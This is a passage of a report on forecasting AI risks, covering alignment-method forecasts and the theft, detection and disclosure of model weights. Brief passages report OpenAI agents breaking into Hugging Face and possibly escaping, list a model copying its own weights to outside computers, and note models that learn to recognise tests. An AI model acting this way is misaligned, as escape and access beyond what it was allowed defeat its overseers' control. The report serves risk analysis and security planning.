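Two groups can also agree because they relied on the same source. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two panels of superforecasters estimate how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent, and the panels gave similar answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* praised the method but noted that one likely way to reach those answers was to find the best-known paper and copy its results. This is a serious concern in alignment, a small field where most people read the same few papers.

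Forecasters may also settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who could each submit a lazy guess, the result of a quick search, or a carefully researched estimate. All three win if they submit the same one, even if it is the lazy guess. Careful work becomes the only stable choice if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do it. Lehmann describes a related experiment with a simple game that paid people for agreeing. Players soon learned to coordinate on untrue answers that paid more, while people on a flat fee were more truthful. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for forecasting, because the game made coordination unusually easy and required no research.

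The choice of reference group can matter more than any of this. For its long-run questions, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching a reference group's forecast. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. A forecaster rewarded for matching the experts would have had good reason to give an answer about eight times as high as one rewarded for matching the superforecasters.

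Reciprocal scoring is best for getting careful work out of people on questions that nobody can score for years. Organizers should keep insiders out of it, include both safety researchers and generalists in every reference group, and ask for sources to check whether both groups relied on the same paper. They should report the result as what skilled people expect other skilled people to say.

### Which way each group is likely to lean

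Many safety researchers chose the field because they were worried about AI, so their forecasts of disaster are likely to be higher than other people's. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found a similar mistake among alignment researchers, who generally didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years but wrongly thought their colleagues did. If an organizer had paid them to match each other's forecasts, they would have moved towards a date that most of them considered too early.

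Researchers who are concerned about AI can still be too optimistic about their own work. Someone who has spent two years on a method for detecting deception may overrate it even if they think the field is failing. Staff at AI developers have similar reasons to expect their company's methods to work, and their careers may depend on those methods. Google's staff were most overoptimistic about the projects they controlled.

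Generalists may default to predicting "no change", as they seem to have done on AI capabilities. In alignment, "no change" could mean either that methods will keep falling short or that there will still be no disasters. Generalists also disagree with each other. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expects more radical change from AI than the forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its tournament.

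A group's record on short-run questions can reveal whether its forecasts on such questions tend to be too high or too low. If safety researchers forecast an average misbehaviour rate of 8% across 30 tests and the actual average is 5%, the organizer can lower their next forecast of the same kind. The organizer shouldn't extend this adjustment to the researchers' views on extinction, because the 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

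### A division of labour

For alignment questions, each group should do the part of the work where its knowledge helps most and its lean does least harm.

Suppose a new training method has reduced misbehaviour on one test, and a funder wants to know whether it will at least halve misbehaviour on scenarios the developer hasn't seen. Specialists who didn't help develop the method should write the question. They know that a method can appear to work because the model has learned to recognize the test, and that a damaged model can look misaligned. They should choose the judge and cut-off, then list the possible outcomes: a reduction of at least half, a smaller reduction, no measurable change, an increase, and an unfinished experiment. They should also rate how predictable the result is.

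Generalists should set the base rate, using a list of comparable methods that specialists have checked. For example, if they found 20 published methods that worked on one test, and 12 of those also worked on new scenarios, the base rate would be 60%. That estimate would probably be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish successes.

Insiders can correct a base rate drawn from published results by reporting unpublished ones. Suppose staff at several developers report another 15 methods that worked on one test, two of which also worked on new scenarios. Adding these to 12 successes among 20 published methods gives a combined base rate of 14 out of 35, or 40%. As with other insider forecasts, staff should report the counts before giving any probability. If companies won't share their failures with each other, an outside custodian can pool the counts.

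## Forecasting the security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and both the thief and the company may prefer to keep the theft quiet. Some thefts may never become public, so forecasters have to predict what people will discover and admit as well as what thieves will do.

### What a thief gains, and the five security levels

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished model without paying to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a stolen model would pose much the same risks as one whose weights the developer had published, possibly with none of the safeguards. Thieves could run it unmonitored, without the reputational and legal risks that restrain a developer, and the developer couldn't take the copy back.

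In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) for each. A company at SL3 should be able to stop attackers in the third class but not those in the fourth. The figures below come from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget up to | Typical duration |
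|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | $10,000 | Weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | $1 million | Months |
| SL4 | Intelligence agencies on standard operations | $10 million | A year |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | $1 billion | Several years |

A company that meets a level can still face a substantial risk of theft. Dean counts a company as meeting a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt that lasts less than two months. If attackers of that class tried again every two months, and the attempts were independent, their chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^6 = 26% in a year and 60% in three years.

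According to the International AI Safety Report, some developers have publicly promised to protect weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have promised nothing. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, so it aimed below SL4. These are only the companies' own plans. Dean's outside estimate put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in December 2024, assuming about 1,000 staff could work with the weights, and Google perhaps at SL3. He expected companies to start moving to SL3 in 2026. Experts at a January 2026 meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still thought that many developers' security was closer to that of a university or a start-up.

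SL5 is a goal for now. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of the requirements. Dean estimates that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5.

### Theft, detection and disclosure

Suppose the question is whether anyone will credibly report, by a given date, that thieves have taken a leading developer's weights. It resolves yes only if three things happen:

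P(reported) = P(theft) × P(detected if stolen) × P(disclosed if detected)

With invented figures of 20%, 50% and 30%, the answer is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3%. A minister who read "3%" as the chance of theft would be wrong by a factor of almost seven. Very different worlds also produce the same forecast:

| World | Theft | Detected | Disclosed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong security and monitoring, open companies | 4% | 90% | 85% | 3% |
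| The example above | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Weak security and monitoring, secretive companies | 60% | 20% | 25% | 3% |

The outcome doesn't help much either, because if the date passes with no report, the chance that a theft happened falls only from 20% to (0.20 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03) = 17.5%. So a low forecast means that the public probably won't hear of a theft by the date. Judging security from it also requires separate estimates of how likely a theft is to be detected and disclosed.

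Reports will also tend to overrepresent thefts that are more likely to be detected and disclosed. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a state steals the weights, with a 40% chance of detection and a 20% chance of disclosure if detected, and a 5% chance that criminals do, with chances of 80% and 60%. States would account for three-quarters of the risk of theft, but criminals would account for two-thirds of the 3.6% chance of a report. Anyone who relied on the public record would conclude that criminals were the main threat.

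In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private chat group had been using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had access to the model but not a copy of its weights. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond a supplier's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The public learned of the group's access from a journalist's source.

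In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the attack on the 16th. OpenAI took responsibility days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Even then, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported calls for more detail, and the FBI declined to comment. Both cases became public, so we can't use them to estimate what share of incidents become public.

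### What incident reporting laws add

Reporting laws could provide an official source for resolving forecasts, but the American ones cover weight theft poorly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company would not have to report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence agency. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, although the state must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027.

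New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 counted theft of model weights as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that moved the law closer to California's. A forecasting question that relies on the act should therefore quote the definition of a safety incident in force when the question opens.

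Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, to the European Commission's AI Office within five days. These reports are confidential. Companies listed on American stock exchanges generally must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors.

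All these deadlines start when a company discovers the theft or assesses its importance, so they mostly affect the third factor. If better laws raised the chance of disclosure from 30% to 80%, the forecast in the example would rise from 3% to 8%, still well below the 20% chance of theft. An organizer could do more by asking a regulator to resolve the question yes or no from its confidential reports.

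### Where a base rate could come from

According to the International AI Safety Report, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But weights have leaked. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, a copy appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both leaks came through people the developer had chosen to trust, so they don't show how often outsiders break in.

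A record with no thefts still allows an estimate. If five leading developers have each had weights worth stealing for three years, with no confirmed theft, the record covers 15 company-years. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible annual rate of theft as equally likely, then gives a 76% chance (16/21) of no confirmed theft in the next five company-years, and so a 24% chance of at least one in the coming year. This is probably too high, because few people would start out thinking a 90% rate as likely as a 1% rate. The estimate also covers only confirmed thefts.

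**Theft of other trade secrets.** *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* uses the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion to develop. China stole many of the plans. The case shows that a determined state can defeat a well-funded defender, but examples chosen from famous thefts leave out the failed attempts. Designs are also easier to carry than weights. Dean compares about 2 terabytes for a model with 1 kilobyte for an important research idea, which an employee could memorize.

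Past spying gives forecasters a more usable rate. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of an AI company's key staff are leaking secrets, based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 1,000 staff would almost certainly include at least one leaker, and a group of 100 would have a 39% chance of including one (1 − 0.995^100). This is only the first step of an estimate, because a leaker still has to get the weights out.

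**Breaches at comparable firms** are common enough to count, and include the unauthorized use of Mythos and an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. A forecaster would also need to know what share of breaches reach the most protected files, which companies rarely publish. Past breaches may also be becoming a less reliable guide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *The AI Security Landscape* that AI agents can now carry out complex cybersecurity tasks by themselves, including finding new flaws. Defenders have such agents too, so it isn't clear how much a forecaster should adjust the breach rate.

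### The published forecasts

Published forecasts of weight theft come from very small groups. One Metaculus question is whether the weights of any frontier developer's model will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. Six forecasters put the probability at 57% in late 2024 on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, and seven put it at 68% on *Forecasting AI Futures*, a 2025 Metaculus page.

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* covers a narrower event, in which Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it believes a cyberattack took its weights. The market had 36 traders, and its price was 41% in May 2026. Two trading bots that explained their bets put the chance at 18% and about 25%, mainly because the theft would have to succeed and the company would then have to announce it.

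The Manifold price is inconsistent with the Metaculus forecast. If the risk is constant, Metaculus's 57% over five years means about 16% a year, while Manifold's 41% over the seven months left in 2026 means about 60% a year. Manifold's yearly rate should be the lower of the two, because its question requires a company to admit the theft and excludes ordinary leaks. The Manifold price was probably far too high. It also took little money to move, since one of the bots lowered it from 43.3% to 39.6% by staking 78 units of play money.

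Other forecasts are even less informative. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* stood at 50% with three traders, which may be little more than the market's starting price. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had taken any of OpenAI's own weights.

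In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), a larger crowd of 57 forecasters gave a median probability of 1% to a leak or hack of Meta's OPT-175B by the end of 2022. No leak or hack occurred, so their Brier score was almost perfect. Meta's LLaMA leaked two months after that deadline, so a slightly longer question about any of Meta's models would have made the same forecasters look badly overconfident.

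In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027 and American officials find out within a month. The theft is one step in a story and has no probability attached. Dean also polled security professionals at AI security workshops, who strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

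A figure from LEAP or RAND's forecasters would be more useful than any of these, but none is easy to find. LEAP has run a wave on security and geopolitics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its closest forecasts with published highlights are on cybercrime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Those totals also depend on whether victims report their losses. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus forecast in December 2025 was a 20% chance that the United States or Britain would pass tax incentives for independent AI security audits before 2029.

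### Wording the question

Manifold's rule covers only cyberattacks, so an employee who walked out with a copy might not count. A better question would say how it treats each of these cases:

- an employee or contractor copies the weights
- a customer or researcher with permission to hold the weights publishes them
- someone uses the model without permission but doesn't copy it
- a model copies its own weights to outside computers
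- a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, which is called distillation

Distillation is easy to confuse with theft of the weights, but it doesn't require access to them. In September 2026, American security agencies warned that six Chinese companies had used distillation on a large scale to copy the abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

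The question should also have separate deadlines for the theft and its disclosure. Hackers got into OpenAI's internal forum in 2023, and the public found out in 2024. Question writers might therefore ask whether a named developer, a government or a court will state before 2030 that someone copied closed weights without permission before 2028. The two extra years allow for slow disclosures.

### Who should forecast it

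No study has scored these groups on weight theft, so the table rests on what each is in a position to know.

| Group | Best placed to judge | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | How hard a theft would be at each level | They see successful break-ins all the time, and some sell protection against them |
| Officials with classified knowledge | Which states are trying, and whether one has succeeded | They can't explain their reasons, and may trust information more because it is secret |
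| Company staff | Their own defences and near misses | They may overrate systems they built, and know only one company |
| Generalists | Whether and when companies disclose | They can't easily tell a serious flaw from a minor one |
| Open markets | The effect of public news | They have few traders, and the traders can cause or leak the event |

Officials' forecasts deserve more weight here than American analysts' record on geopolitics would justify, because an official may already know of a theft that no company has announced, which would settle the first factor.

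The specialists should have varied expertise. Nevo and colleagues identified 38 kinds of attack on weights, including attacks by insiders and through compromised suppliers, and someone who knows one kind well may know little about the others.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a suitable procedure for estimating theft, detection and disclosure. It splits a risk into factors, and experts research and discuss each one before giving a best guess and a range. The same experts estimate every factor, because thinking about one helps with the others. This matters for theft because the kind of thief affects how likely the company is to notice. An organizer could have everyone estimate all three factors but give more weight to specialists and officials on theft, to security staff on detection, and to generalists on disclosure.

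Suppose the ranges are 10% to 30% for theft, 30% to 70% for detection and 15% to 50% for disclosure. Multiplying the three lowest figures gives 0.45%, and multiplying the three highest gives 10.5%. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because all three estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme. A better method is to draw a random value from each range several thousand times and look at the spread of the products.

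### Why not a public market

Someone able to steal a model could buy yes contracts on its theft, take the weights and announce it. In a small market the profit would be tiny compared with the million dollars that a criminal syndicate might spend on an operation, so few people would steal weights for that reason alone. The market is more likely to change what a thief does afterwards, because a thief who had meant to keep the weights private would now earn money by proving the theft, and the simplest proof is to publish the weights.

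A market can also expose a weakness to attackers. If the price of a contract naming one company jumps from 5% to 20% overnight, they may conclude that an insider has seen a problem and try that company first. Unwanted publicity can follow even when nobody means harm. In 2023 a Manifold market revealed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI before its release, and the nonprofit behind the statement wanted the market deleted, according to *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement*. One trader who had signed the statement said she waited until it was public to bet, but a market can't rely on every insider to do that.

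Supporters of markets can reply that a price rise would push a careless company to improve its security. A regulator given the same warning privately could also push the company, without alerting attackers.

### A closed panel that publishes one figure

A closed panel avoids most of these dangers. A neutral body could recruit about 15 people, including security specialists, cleared officials, staff from several developers and generalists. It would pay them for their time and accuracy, and ban them from betting on the subject. It would share their individual forecasts and reasoning only with the regulators and company security teams who can act on them.

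The public would see one combined figure for the whole industry, the chance of a theft by a given date, rounded to the nearest five percentage points. The panel should not publish the chance of a publicly reported theft. If readers knew that the chance of a theft was 20% and the chance of a reported theft was 3%, they could work out that a theft had only a 15% chance of being reported, which would encourage thieves. The panel should publish on fixed dates, because readers would take an unscheduled update as a sign that something had happened.

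A forecast of weight theft may lead companies to improve their security and so prevent the theft, making the forecasters look too pessimistic. Also asking them for the chance of theft "if security stays at today's level" would at least record how much they expect better security to reduce the risk.

Outsiders also can't check the panel, and its main question may never resolve correctly. The panel can instead build a track record by forecasting security exercises. A developer hires a test team to try to reach a decoy file within two months, and the panel forecasts whether the team will succeed and whether the developer's staff will notice. Ten exercises a year across five companies would give the panel 20 scored questions a year, and the results would improve its estimates of theft and detection. Test teams have smaller budgets than states and must obey the law, so their success rate would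 probably understate the danger from the most capable attackers.
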